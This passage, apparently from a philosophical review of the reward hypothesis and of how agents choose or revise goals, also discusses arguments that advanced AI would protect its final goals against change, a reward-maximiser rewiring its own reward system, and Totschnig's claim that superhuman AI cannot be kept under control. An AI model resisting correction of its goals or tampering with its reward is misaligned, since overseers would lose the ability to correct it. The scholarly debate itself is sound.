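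Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that completeness excludes goals whose parts cannot be compared. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they suggest that happiness and justice may be incomparable, as may a walk on the beach and breakfast. A stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it can't be called "greater" without saying in what respect.

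Suppose a town council wants happy citizens and fair trials, and has to choose between paying for a festival and paying for legal aid. It may have no view on which is better, which is different from thinking they are equally good. If it thought they were equally good, an extra £10 for the festival would settle the matter, and it obviously wouldn't. A reward would give each option a number, and so would commit the council to an exchange rate between happiness and justice that it never agreed to. The council has to spend the money on something, but its choice need not reveal such a rate, because it might choose the festival this year and legal aid next year without having changed its mind. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan are not against using rewards, but they want researchers to know what they are assuming and to stay open to other ways of describing goals.

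A friendly goal can lead to circular preferences, which transitivity rules out and which Bowling and colleagues think no coherent goal could have. Suppose a robot cooks for three flatmates and tries to serve whatever most of them prefer. The first ranks curry above pasta above soup, the second ranks pasta above soup above curry, and the third ranks soup above curry above pasta. Two of the three prefer curry to pasta, two prefer pasta to soup, and two prefer soup to curry. The robot's preferences are therefore circular, although none of the flatmates' are. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem with majority voting in the eighteenth century. The robot could give each dish points for its place in each ranking, but all three dishes would then tie, and the robot would no longer be serving what most of the flatmates prefer.

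Bowling and colleagues show that a goal with a limit attached can violate independence, meaning that mixing the same third outcome into two options can reverse the preference between them. An example of a goal with a limit is a delivery firm wanting its van to deliver as many parcels as possible while using no more than 10 litres of fuel a day on average.

| Plan | Average parcels | Average litres |
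|---|---|---|
| Route A | 50 | 10 |
| Route B | 80 | 14 |
| Route C | 40 | 6 |
| Toss a coin between A and C | 45 | 8 |
| Toss a coin between B and C | 60 | 10 |

The firm prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. But it prefers tossing a coin between B and C to tossing a coin between A and C, because the fuel saved on C makes up for the extra fuel used on B. The firm could satisfy independence by replacing the limit with a penalty for each litre of fuel. But using route B every day, which the firm had meant to rule out, might then be acceptable if B delivered enough parcels.

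Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study goals that break continuity by putting safety strictly first. Suppose a lift operator prefers a fast safe ride to a slow safe ride, and either of them to a fatal crash. Continuity requires that some gamble between the fast safe ride and the crash be exactly as good as the slow ride. If she would accept no chance of a crash, however small, for the sake of speed, no such gamble exists. Such a goal needs a two-part reward. The agent compares its options by safety first, and by speed only to break ties.

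An operator who put safety first and used speed only to break ties would accept any delay to make a ride safer by one chance in a billion. Every real lift carries some risk, so exact ties would almost never happen and speed would almost never count. Most people would probably prefer a very large penalty for a crash. If a faster ride is worth 10 points and a crash loses 10 million, the operator will accept an extra risk of up to one in a million for the faster ride. People can disagree about that trade-off, but a single number can express it.

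### The condition on time

The fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, applies when the same step comes before two different futures. The step must shrink the gap in value between them by a factor that is the same for every pair of futures. Suppose Carol rates a concert 10 points above a film, and the film 4 points above an evening at home. If a day of waiting has a factor of 0.5, adding a day's wait before each must reduce these gaps to 5 and 2.

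Bowling and colleagues state the condition without assuming that anyone has numbers in her head. Let $t$ be the step, $A$ and $B$ the two futures, and $\gamma(t)$ the factor, which lies between 0 and 1, and let $q$ stand for $1/(1+\gamma(t))$. The agent must be indifferent between two gambles, in which $q$ and $1-q$ are the probabilities:

$$q\,(t \cdot A) + (1-q)\,B \;\sim\; q\,(t \cdot B) + (1-q)\,A$$

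In Carol's case, the first gamble is a two-thirds chance of waiting a day for the concert and a one-third chance of seeing the film now. The second is a two-thirds chance of waiting a day for the film and a one-third chance of going to the concert now. When $\gamma(t)$ is 1, both gambles have even odds, and the condition means that she doesn't mind whether the concert or the film is the one she may have to wait for.

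Alice's wish for matching tables breaks this condition, which allows a first step to shrink the gap between two futures but not to reverse which one is better. She prefers red to blue after a red cloth, and blue to red after a blue one. A wish never to serve guests the same dinner twice also breaks the condition, unless the state includes what they ate last time.

Bowling and colleagues built on Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh's *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, which starts from the weaker requirement that the past never changes which of two futures is better. Describing an agent's preferences then takes two numbers for each step, a reward and a multiplier on the value of everything that follows. Suppose an airline loses Carol's luggage on the first day of her holiday. She still prefers the boat trip to the museum, but without her things she enjoys both half as much.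 Deducting points for the lost luggage would not shrink the gap in value between the two outings, so describing her preferences also needs a multiplier of 0.5. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proved that a plain sum of rewards is enough only under a stronger condition, which implies that an agent can plan each part of a course of events independently of the others.

In Bowling and colleagues' theorem, the factor $\gamma(t)$ does the multiplier's job, except that it can't be more than 1. If a ranking meets all five conditions, there is a reward $r(t)$ for each step such that the value of a history $h$ with the step $t$ added at the front is

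$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

and the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. These rewards are fixed apart from the choice of scale, so doubling all of them expresses the same goal. The discount factor may vary from step to step, which makes this a more generous reading of "cumulative sum" than the usual one.

If the ranking meets only the first four conditions, one number per step is still enough, provided it may depend on the whole history. The reward for a step is then the amount by which it changes the value of the history so far:

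$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

At the restaurant, Bob would get 0 for the first cloth and 1 for the second if it matched. Adding memory, which fixed Alice's reward, therefore works for every coherent goal, although a real agent may not be able to remember enough. Whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on how much memory the reward may use and on whether incoherent goals count as goals. Bowling and colleagues say they have specified what the hypothesis requires, without confirming or refuting it. Psychologists have repeatedly shown that people's choices break the first four conditions. Bowling and colleagues answer that people's goals are separate from how they behave while pursuing them.

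In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to words. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the ranking that the whole set of rewards produces. Two quite different sets of rewards can therefore express the same goal, and two that look alike may express different goals. For example, a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours might reward herself each day for beating the previous day's time. If there is no penalty for slower days, she can collect the most reward by running slowly every other day, so that she can always improve the next day. Her goal can be expressed as a reward, but she needs to penalise herself for getting slower as well.

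### One patient or two

Silver and colleagues had written that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of several objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Peter Vamplew and eleven colleagues reply that some sensible compromises don't correspond to any set of weights. They want agents to receive a separate reward for each objective.

Suppose a carer works ten hours a day and has two patients who live far apart. She can spend all ten hours with one, or visit both and lose two hours to driving, which leaves four hours for each. A designer might score her day by giving each patient's hours a weight and adding them up, or by counting only the hours of the patient who got less.

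| Day | Hours with each patient | Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | Smaller of the two totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with the first | 10, 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| All with the second | 0, 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Some with each | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No weights can make the shared day score highest. If the first patient's hours have weight $w$ and the second's have weight $1 - w$, the two one-patient days score $10w$ and $10(1 - w)$. One of these is always at least 5, while the shared day always scores 4. But if the reward is given at the end of the day and equals the smaller of the two patients' totals, the shared day scores 4 and the one-patient days score 0.

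Vamplew and his colleagues are therefore right that adding up weighted objectives is not enough. A defender of Sutton can answer that the smaller total is also a single number, so the example shows only that the designer combined the objectives badly. But calculating that number requires a separate record of each patient's hours, so the defender's solution uses much of what Vamplew and his colleagues asked for.

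The same fix does not work if the carer's goal is instead to make the smaller of the two patients' *average* hours as large as possible. Suppose she tosses a coin each morning and spends the whole day with one patient. Each patient then gets five hours a day on average, compared with four when she visits both. The coin toss is therefore better under this goal, although patients who need a visit every day would presumably prefer the other one. Under the goal of raising the smaller average, a day with either patient for certain is worth 0, but a coin toss between those two days is worth 5. This violates independence, so no single reward can express the goal, however much the agent remembers.

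Vamplew and his colleagues also argue from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals pursue food, water, company and relief from pain, and even their appetite for salt depends on several signals from the mouth, gut and blood. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that having many drives doesn't by itself refute the reward hypothesis. A fixed formula could combine them into one number, giving water more weight when the state records that the animal is thirsty. The drives that are a problem for the hypothesis are those that work like the delivery firm's fuel limit, requiring the animal to stay above some minimum on average.

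A better argument for separate rewards is that they help an agent adapt. If the first patient recovers, an agent that has learned how each kind of day affects each patient can change its plans at once, while one that has seen only a combined score has to relearn much of this. That is a good reason for engineers to use several rewards, but Sutton's hypothesis doesn't require one number to be the most convenient form for learning. Vamplew and his colleagues also think that building a very general AI around one number would be too dangerous even if it worked.

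### Caution, and keeping a way back

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one, because training in a complicated environment seldom finds the best policy and may produce a mediocre one. They proved that, by this standard, one Markov reward can replace several only when the goal is a fixed weighting of them. Except in trivial cases, no single Markov reward can express the other goals they consider, such as raising the smallest expected return or meeting as many targets as possible.

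They also proved a result about caution. Suppose an agent can have 5 points for certain or an even chance of 11 and nothing. The gamble is worth 5.5 on average, but a cautious agent might prefer the certain 5. Economists often describe such an agent as valuing the square root of its total, or a similar function, which makes the certain 5 worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. Replacing each reward with its square root doesn't have the same effect, because rewards of 9 and 16 add up to 25, whose square root is 5, while their separate square roots add up to 7.

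Skalse and Abate proved that no other Markov reward would work either. Their proof covers the standard formulas for caution and discount factors of at least 0.5, a range that includes nearly all those used in practice. Suppose the same agent already has 100 points. Taking the certain 5 would give it 105, whose square root is about 10.25, while the average square root from the gamble is about 10.27, so it gambles. Its choice depends on what it has already received, which a Markov reward doesn't take into account. Adding the running total to the state solves the problem, so Silver and colleagues were right that a single reward can represent this kind of caution if the state includes enough information.

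Another kind of caution is harder to express as a reward. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan cite a puzzle by the French economist Maurice Allais. Many people would rather have £1 million for certain than a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people would rather have a 10 per cent chance of £5 million than an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. If getting nothing has a value of 0, the first choice implies that an 11 per cent chance of £1 million is worth more than a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, and the second implies the opposite. These choices break independence, so a memory of past rewards will not help. Some people change one of their answers when they see this, but others stick to both.

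Skalse and Abate's third class of goals concerns what an agent *could* do. Suppose a robot exploring a cave must always be able to get back to the entrance. It doesn't have to go back, so no event in its history counts as success. Dropping off a ledge is fine in a cave where a passage leads back up, but not in a cave with an identical ledge and no passage. A designer who knows a cave's layout can write a suitable reward for it by penalising every place with no way back, but Skalse and Abate proved that no single Markov reward does this for every cave.

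The robot's memory may not help, because a history records only what happened. Two robots could have identical histories even if only one of them could have got out. Bowling and colleagues' theorem does not cover such a goal, since they define goals as rankings of histories. But they allow for a designer who observes more than the agent does, and a designer with a map of each cave could send the right rewards. Skalse and Abate would object that working out these rewards for each environment is laborious, and that reinforcement learning is meant to let machines cope with places nobody has mapped.

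Skalse and Abate point to specialised methods that already let machines pursue some such goals, including those that involve several objectives, caution or, in some cases, what is possible. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) keeps the single reward but replaces the sum with other ways of combining rewards over time. For instance, a mountaineer who cares only about the highest point she reaches would want the largest reward of the trip, not the total. The method works whether or not the reward hypothesis is true.

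### The same theorems for mad goals

All these results are about the form of a goal, not its subject. Swapping "cured" and "infected" throughout a medical charity's ranking of every possible history produces a monstrous ranking, but it meets exactly the same conditions as the original, so if a reward can express one, a reward can express the other. Similarly, a machine whose goal is to have matching heaps of pebbles on two beaches has the same problem as Alice, and the same small memory solves it.

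Some of the goals that are hardest to write as a reward are sane, such as being fair to two patients or keeping a way out of a cave. The pebble collector's goal needs only one point per pebble. Hume's man, if he cares about his money and his finger but not about the end of the world, needs only a point for each pound and a large penalty for each scratch. His goal is easier to write as a reward than the carer's wish to see both her patients.

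## How an agent could choose or revise its goals, 2008–2026

A designer who can express any goal as a reward still has to choose a goal. Critics of the goal-achievement definition would like an intelligent agent to choose its own, but there is an argument that no agent could choose its final goal the way it chooses everything else.

Suppose a machine has no final goal yet and has to choose between collecting pebbles and curing patients. Unless it chooses at random, it needs a criterion. If the criterion is a further goal, such as being useful to people, the machine will cure patients as a means to that goal. Being useful is then its final goal, and either it didn't choose that goal or it needed another criterion to choose it, which raises the same question again. If the criterion isn't a goal, the machine may simply judge that patients matter more than pebbles. But then it didn't choose by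 working out what would bring the most reward, so reward maximisation doesn't explain the choice.

The same regress applies to people. If a woman leaves banking for nursing because she wants her work to matter, she either never chose to want that or chose it for some other reason.

The last step of the argument is weaker than it looks, because an agent's reason for a choice is different from the history that shaped the agent. Training might reward a machine for advice that people still endorse years later, and the machine might acquire a habit of judging what is worthwhile. Reward would explain why the machine had this habit, but the machine wouldn't use the habit to get reward. Similarly, evolution may explain why people can do arithmetic, but people don't do arithmetic to have more children. Reward would still not show that the machine's judgements were correct.

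### Ways to stop the regress

The simplest answer is that an agent starts with a goal it didn't choose, like Häggström's paperclip machine. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, describes a more flexible version, in which higher goals adjust lower ones. A machine might make paperclips until there were enough, then turn to something else because its higher goal was to serve humanity. Dennis thinks many people would call this machine fully autonomous, although its highest goal never changes. Such an agent is coherent, but accepting this answer means conceding the critics' point that choosing a final goal isn't part of what the definition measures.

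Another answer is that something outside the agent chooses its goals. If that is a designer, the same question arises about how she chose her own goals. Evolution ends this regress because it has no goals and merely preserves whatever helped animals reproduce. It can explain why people want what they want, which may well include revenge, but the explanation gives them no reason to think those things are worth wanting.

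In the remaining answer, the agent has no highest goal and adjusts its goals to fit one another, as Richardson's cellist did when she worked out what being a good daughter required. Fitting goals together need not become a final goal itself, because people can follow a standard without pursuing it as a goal, as they follow the rules of arithmetic when adding up a bill. This seems the best of the three answers for people. It is harder to combine with a single fixed reward, because the designer has already settled how much each aim counts and left the agent nothing to adjust. It also does not help the pebble collector, which has only one goal.

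### A bird that does better by caring less about worms

Engineers have mostly chosen the agent's goal themselves. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010), whose lead author Satinder Singh later co-wrote *Reward is enough*, showed that it can be a mistake to give the agent the designer's own aim, though that is the obvious choice. Singh and his colleagues separate an agent's reward from its fitness, the standard by which evolution or a designer would judge its whole life, and search for the reward that leads to the highest fitness.

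In one experiment, a simulated bird lives in three short dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of one corridor, and the bird can't see it without standing on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The rewards that Singh and colleagues tried combine eating with novelty:

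$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Here $\phi_F$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place, and the two $\beta$s are weights. Novelty is therefore 0 for an action the bird took one step ago and 0.99 for one it last took 100 steps ago.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms eaten |
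|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird plans as if its current observation contained everything relevant, so it can't keep track of which corridors it has just checked. It also expects worms where it has found them before. A bird rewarded only for eating usually gets stuck, and does far worse than one that moves at random. With the best reward, the bird keeps going to places it hasn't visited lately and finds worms on the way. Taking an action it hasn't taken for 100 steps gives it more than six times as much reward as eating does, yet it eats over 370 times as many worms as the bird rewarded only for eating.

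In another experiment, the food was in two boxes that the agent had to open, and in one version there was no food for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward made opening boxes attractive in itself, so the agent spent its early life playing with them and was ready when the food arrived. Under some other rewards, the agent kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

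How much a different reward helps depends on the agent's limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. If it couldn't plan at all, it moved at random whatever its reward. If it could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, no reward did better than one given only for eating. Between these extremes, adding a reward for novelty helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two more steps of planning. When they hid the worm again, a bird with the best reward ate about 65 per cent as many worms in the long run as one that could remember and reason about where it had looked.

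The bird seeks novelty as a final goal, whether or not it leads to worms, while the researchers use it as a means of getting worms eaten. Singh and colleagues think that play and curiosity in animals have a similar origin, and that even sex is only a predictor of reproductive success. So a final goal can look pointless and still serve the process that produced it. But the researchers, not the bird, chose novelty, by searching for the reward that best served an aim they had already fixed.

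### Agents that set their own goals

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys agents that choose more of their own goals. "Autotelic" combines the Greek words for "self" and "end". Each goal is a pair $(z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact description, such as "red block on the shelf", and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards it. Engineers supply both in ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas an autotelic agent generates goals and judges its own success.

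The agent still needs a way to decide which goal to try next. One common rule is to practise the task with the fastest recent improvement, which researchers call learning progress. Suppose a robot arm's success rate has recently risen from 94 to 95 per cent at pushing a block and from 20 to 45 per cent at stacking two, but has stayed at zero at fetching a block from behind a glass wall. The arm will practise stacking until its progress slows, then turn to another task. The rule steers it away from tasks that are too easy or impossible. Rewarding surprise would be riskier, since the agent may sit in front of a screen of random static for ever.

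By the rough test of whether an agent would keep a goal that no longer helped with anything else, stacking is instrumental, because the arm drops it once there is nothing more to learn from it. The arm's final goal, which engineers gave it, is to learn. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) makes a similar point about this whole family of methods, in which an engineered signal or generator still defines what counts as progress. The distinction is less clear while the arm is stacking, because the part that controls its movements then aims only at stacked blocks, and a separate part keeps track of learning.

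Newer agents use language models to write their goals in ordinary words. Some invent both goals and the rewards for reaching them, while others, as *HERAKLES* (2025) notes, order a ready-made set. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that generates its own tasks, but acknowledges that the agent only appears to choose its goals because its implementation still limits it. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), agents with no assigned task settled into carrying out projects, investigating their own methods or philosophising. Nobody had given them a criterion for choosing among these activities, though their training presumably influenced the choice a great deal.

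*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models from 2025 with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 rounds, the player picked one of six potions and guessed its recipe. Nobody got extra pay for learning recipes. People explored the potions gradually and in different ways. Most models either found one recipe and kept using it or did surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model differed little. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as a student in the original study, helped only a little.

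A model that always brews the one potion it knows will succeed every time, so it may be choosing well if its aim is to brew correct potions. The people may have wanted to learn, or to avoid boredom. Both probably chose potions as a means to some other goal, and the experiment is better evidence of their unstated aims in the game than of how either would choose a final goal.

### Subtasks in OaK

In a 2025 talk, Sutton presented a more ambitious design called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. The agent looks for useful features in its experience and sets itself the subtask of reaching a situation where a given feature is strong. It then learns an option for doing this and a model of what usually happens when it uses that option, so that it can plan in large steps.

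For example, the pebble collector might notice that it can see much further from the top of a dune. It makes reaching the top a subtask, learns a good way up, and learns that the climb takes about five minutes. It can then plan to climb the dune, look for a good patch and drive there, without considering each movement of its wheels. In an earlier version of the idea by Sutton and several colleagues, an agent working on a subtask still counts its ordinary reward and gets a bonus for ending where the feature is strong, so the collector has a reason not to throw away its pebbles to climb faster.

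OaK's subtasks come from the agent's own experience, so its designers need not have thought of dunes. But these subtasks are all instrumental goals. The main reward stays fixed, and the agent keeps features that help it plan to get more of that reward. The design might explain how a child with a few basic drives comes to want to stack cups, but not how she could begin to doubt one of those drives. Silver and Sutton's separate proposal to let users' feedback adjust the reward would allow the main goal to change, but the change would come from outside the agent.

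### Why an agent would keep its goal

A machine that could rewrite its own program might be able to change its final goal without help, but it might not want to. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to protect their goals, and Bostrom developed the argument in 2012. Häggström later applied the same reasoning to his paperclip machine, arguing that an agent has to judge a new goal by its present one. The pebble collector won't switch to seashells, because it predicts that it would end up with fewer pebbles. It would still change its instrumental goals freely as it learned.

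Bostrom allows some exceptions, in which an agent's existing goals favour a change of goals. If others can inspect the agent's goals, it may need to value keeping promises for its own sake before they will make deals with it. Others may also prefer that it had different goals, which can give it a reason to change. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or part of a goal may be so unlikely to matter that it isn't worth storing.

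In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test such claims for agents with randomly selected desires, and finds that rationality biases these agents towards preserving their desires. This supports Bostrom, although the bias doesn't guarantee that an agent will preserve its desires.

Bostrom's argument assumes that an agent judges the future by its present goals. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who is offered a device that would keep her in ecstasy for life without harming her health. She will refuse if she judges the offer by her present goals, because the device would make her stop caring about them, but she will accept if she judges it by the sum of her future rewards. Similarly, a machine whose goal is pebbles has a reason to leave its reward system alone, while a machine whose goal is reward has a reason to rewire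 itself and forget about pebbles. A strict reward-maximiser is therefore less likely to keep pursuing what its designers had in mind than Bostrom's argument suggests.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, objects that dropping a goal is never a failure to take the means to it. Once the collector has given up pebbles, it no longer has a goal that requires it to gather them. This resembles the earlier point that a would-be poisoner can avoid irrationality by giving up his plan instead of buying arsenic.

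The objection may be right about what rationality requires, but Bostrom's prediction doesn't depend on anyone being irrational. If a machine always takes the action that it expects to lead to the most pebbles, it won't deliberately give up pebbles, whether or not doing so would be a mistake. The timing also matters less when the change takes a while. If the collector decides on Monday to have its goal replaced on Tuesday, it still wants pebbles when it makes that decision.

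### Totschnig's reply

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) that a general AI might well change its final goal. He calls the opposing view the finality argument. In one version, which resembles the regress, only a higher goal could justify changing the final goal, and by definition there isn't one. Totschnig accepts that two quick replies are inconclusive. One is that people do change their life's direction, but perhaps only because they never had a clear final goal. The other is that refusing to reconsider a goal seems stupid, though it may seem so only by human standards.

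Totschnig's main reply is that an agent's goals are not separate from its understanding of the world. The meaning of a goal can change as the agent learns, much as Taylor argued about pebbles. Totschnig borrows the example of a superintelligence that has turned all the paper, and all the people who might clip it, into paperclips. It has to decide whether objects that nobody could ever use as paperclips still count as paperclips. If it decides beforehand that they wouldn't, it won't convert the whole universe into them.

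Totschnig thinks no definition is precise enough to avoid this. Even the definition of the metre depends on physics, since it mentions light, a vacuum and the second. Chemists once believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. Someone told to collect phlogiston would now have to give up or guess what the person who gave the instruction would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry.

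This is a good reason to doubt that a goal's practical meaning will stay the same while an agent's knowledge grows enormously. But deciding what counts as a paperclip is different from deciding whether paperclips are worth making.

Totschnig's second argument is meant to cover that decision. He says that a goal has authority only because of a value it is supposed to serve. In his view, a general AI would understand this and so adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of values it recognised. He considers four possible sources of value (the objective world, the agent's own reason, its evolution and its own will) and expects the AI to change its original goal whichever source is the true one.

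Totschnig believes this argument is "incontrovertible", but it seems weaker than the first. If the machine collects pebbles because it values order, then order was its final goal and pebbles were a means, so the regress begins again with order. If it just wants pebbles, it can understand that people expect goals to rest on values and still have no other value by which to judge its own goal. Totschnig's account fits many thoughtful people and might fit machines that learn from what people write, but he would need a further argument to show that it must fit every general intelligence.

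Totschnig concludes that people needn't fear a paperclip AI and can't hope to keep a superhuman AI under control. Even if he is right that such an AI's goals would change, the first conclusion doesn't follow, because its new values could be just as bad for people.

### Changes that nobody chooses

Dennis thinks that AI systems may well change their goals by accident. No agent has a perfect model of the world, so even one that would never knowingly alter its goal might do something that alters it.

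Goals can also change through ordinary learning. Herd and colleagues point out that people learn to pursue money because it leads to other rewards, and that it then becomes rewarding in itself. An instrumental goal becomes a final one without anyone applying a criterion, so the regress never starts. The person doesn't choose this change, though she may approve of the result or regret it.

Engineers could try to prevent such drift by fixing a machine's goals in its program and letting nothing else acquire value. Herd and colleagues warn that this would make it more dangerous for the machine to come to understand its goals differently. They discuss a Christian who helped the poor because God commanded it, and who keeps helping them after losing her faith because helping has come to matter to her in itself. A machine that could value only its original goals would have no such protection.

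## The case for agents that learn from experience, 2025–2026

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), Silver and Sutton argued that AI systems had learned most of what they could from people and would have to learn the rest by acting and seeing what happened. They proposed agents whose rewards would keep changing as users corrected them.

Programs such as AlphaZero learned by trial and error in simulations, where the problems were closed and the rewards exact. Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, can do a much wider range of tasks. But Silver and Sutton doubt that imitating people could lead to discoveries like AlphaZero's in chess and Go.

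Silver and Sutton say agents need to learn from experience partly because most of the data good enough to improve a strong system in mathematics, coding or science had already been used for training, or soon would be. A system also cannot learn that some advice works better than experts expect if an expert scores the advice before anyone has tried it. And a system trained on human reasoning may inherit people's mistakes. One trained 5,000 years ago might have explained a storm by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago might have used Newton's physics. People got past each of these stages by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton expect that machines will have to do the same.

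The history of physics supports only part of their conclusion. It shows that a learner needs experiments, but not that the learner would do better without textbooks, since the physicists who overturned Newton's theory had studied it first.

### A hundred million proofs

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language so that a computer can check the proofs. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof-checking system. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

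A proof checker is close to an ideal source of reward. It is fast and accepts only valid proofs, so AlphaProof could not earn reward for a proof that merely looked right. Few other goals have a checker this fast and reliable. Checking a proof also does not establish whether the theorem is worth proving, and people had chosen the problems at the Olympiad.

### What would change

Silver and Sutton want four changes from the way companies built language models at the time. One is that agents would keep learning from a single continuous stream of experience, perhaps for years. Language models typically answered a question and carried little or nothing over to the next conversation. The new agents could also accept worse results now for better ones much later. For example, an agent teaching a language might spend a dull month on pronunciation because its pupil would understand more by the summer.

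Agents would also do more than exchange text. They could use a computer through its screen and keyboard, run code and check whether it worked, point a telescope, or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

Silver and Sutton propose that agents' rewards come from the consequences of their actions, measured by signals such as exam marks, profits and carbon dioxide levels. They also count a person's opinion as grounded in the world if she has experienced the result, for example by eating a cake and finding it dry. An expert who calls the recipe good after only reading it is judging in advance. People would therefore still be part of the process, but they would judge what happened instead of what they think will happen.

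Finally, agents would not have to reason in human language. Silver and Sutton think words are very unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and expect agents to learn better ones. An agent could also learn a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. A health assistant might use one to estimate how a user's sleep would change if it recommended a gym or a podcast. Silver and Sutton admit that people may find it harder to interpret agents that don't reason in human language.

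### A coach that learns what to reward

Many measurements of the world could serve as a reward, so someone has to decide which an agent should pursue. Silver and Sutton repeat the argument of *Reward is enough* that maximising even one might make an agent broadly capable. But they accept that people want an AI they can direct to whatever they need, and an agent built to maximise a single fixed measurement would not allow that.

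Their answer has two levels. A user states an aim, and a neural network turns the available measurements into a reward suited to it. The agent learns to maximise that reward. Meanwhile the user says how satisfied she is, and her feedback adjusts the network. In symbols, if $x_t$ stands for the measurements at step $t$, $g$ for the user's aim and $\theta$ (theta) for the network's adjustable numbers, the reward is

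$$r_t = f_\theta(x_t, g)$$

At the lower level, the agent looks for the policy $\pi_\theta$ that earns the greatest return from $f_\theta$. At the upper level, the system looks for the $\theta$ whose policy leaves the user most satisfied:

$$\max_\theta\; U(\pi_\theta)$$

Suppose Maya tells a health agent to improve her fitness. At first the network gives a point for every 1,000 steps she takes in a day and every hour she sleeps, and deducts a point for every five beats per minute her resting heart rate is above 60. The agent compares a plan of long evening runs with one of shorter walks.

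| Plan | Steps a day | Hours of sleep | Resting heart rate | Reward at first | Reward after her complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening runs | 14,000 | 6 | 65 | 14 + 6 − 1 = 19 | 14 + 24 − 1 = 37 |
| Shorter walks | 9,000 | 8 | 70 | 9 + 8 − 2 = 15 | 9 + 32 − 2 = 39 |

The agent recommends the runs. After a month, Maya reports that she is exhausted, and the network raises the reward for an hour of sleep from one point to four. The walks now score higher, so the agent recommends them instead. Maya might give feedback once a week while her tracker sends thousands of readings, which is why Silver and Sutton think a little human data could support a lot of learning.

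Maya supplies the aim, and her reaction corrects how the network measures it. The agent changes its plans but does not decide what fitness is for. Any subtasks the agent set itself, as in Sutton's OaK design, would serve the resulting reward.

### Whether language models have goals

Sutton argued more bluntly in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025). Citing McCarthy's definition, he said that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence" and that large language models have none. In their main phase of training, these models learn to predict the next word, or part of a word, in human-written text. When Patel suggested that this was their goal, Sutton answered that having a goal means trying to affect what happens, and that predicting a word does not influence what the word will be.

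Sutton also concluded that an agent with a goal can find out whether it did the right thing, because the right thing is whatever brings reward. In his view, a model that imitates people has no such standard, so there is no right thing for it to say and nothing against which it can check what it has learned. It can predict what a person would say, but he doesn't think it predicts what will happen, because it does not change when events surprise it.

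Patel's best reply was that after training language models to imitate, companies now also reward them for solving problems. A model trained this way had just reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, and he argued that it surely had the goal of getting the answers right. Sutton partly agreed. He said that in mathematics models "can have a goal to find the proof", and that people do in some way give them that goal. But he thinks mathematics is a special case, because working out what follows from assumptions is only computation, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned by acting.

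That concession limits the argument to models that have only imitated, which were no longer the ones people were arguing about. Coding falls between mathematics and the physical world, and Silver and Sutton's own paper describes systems that learn from running code and observing the result. Sutton's test for whether a system has a goal also counts against him. The test is whether outcomes explain the system better than its mechanism does. A developer who watches a coding agent rewrite a program until it passes its tests will predict the agent far better by supposing that it wants the tests to pass than by following its billions of multiplications.

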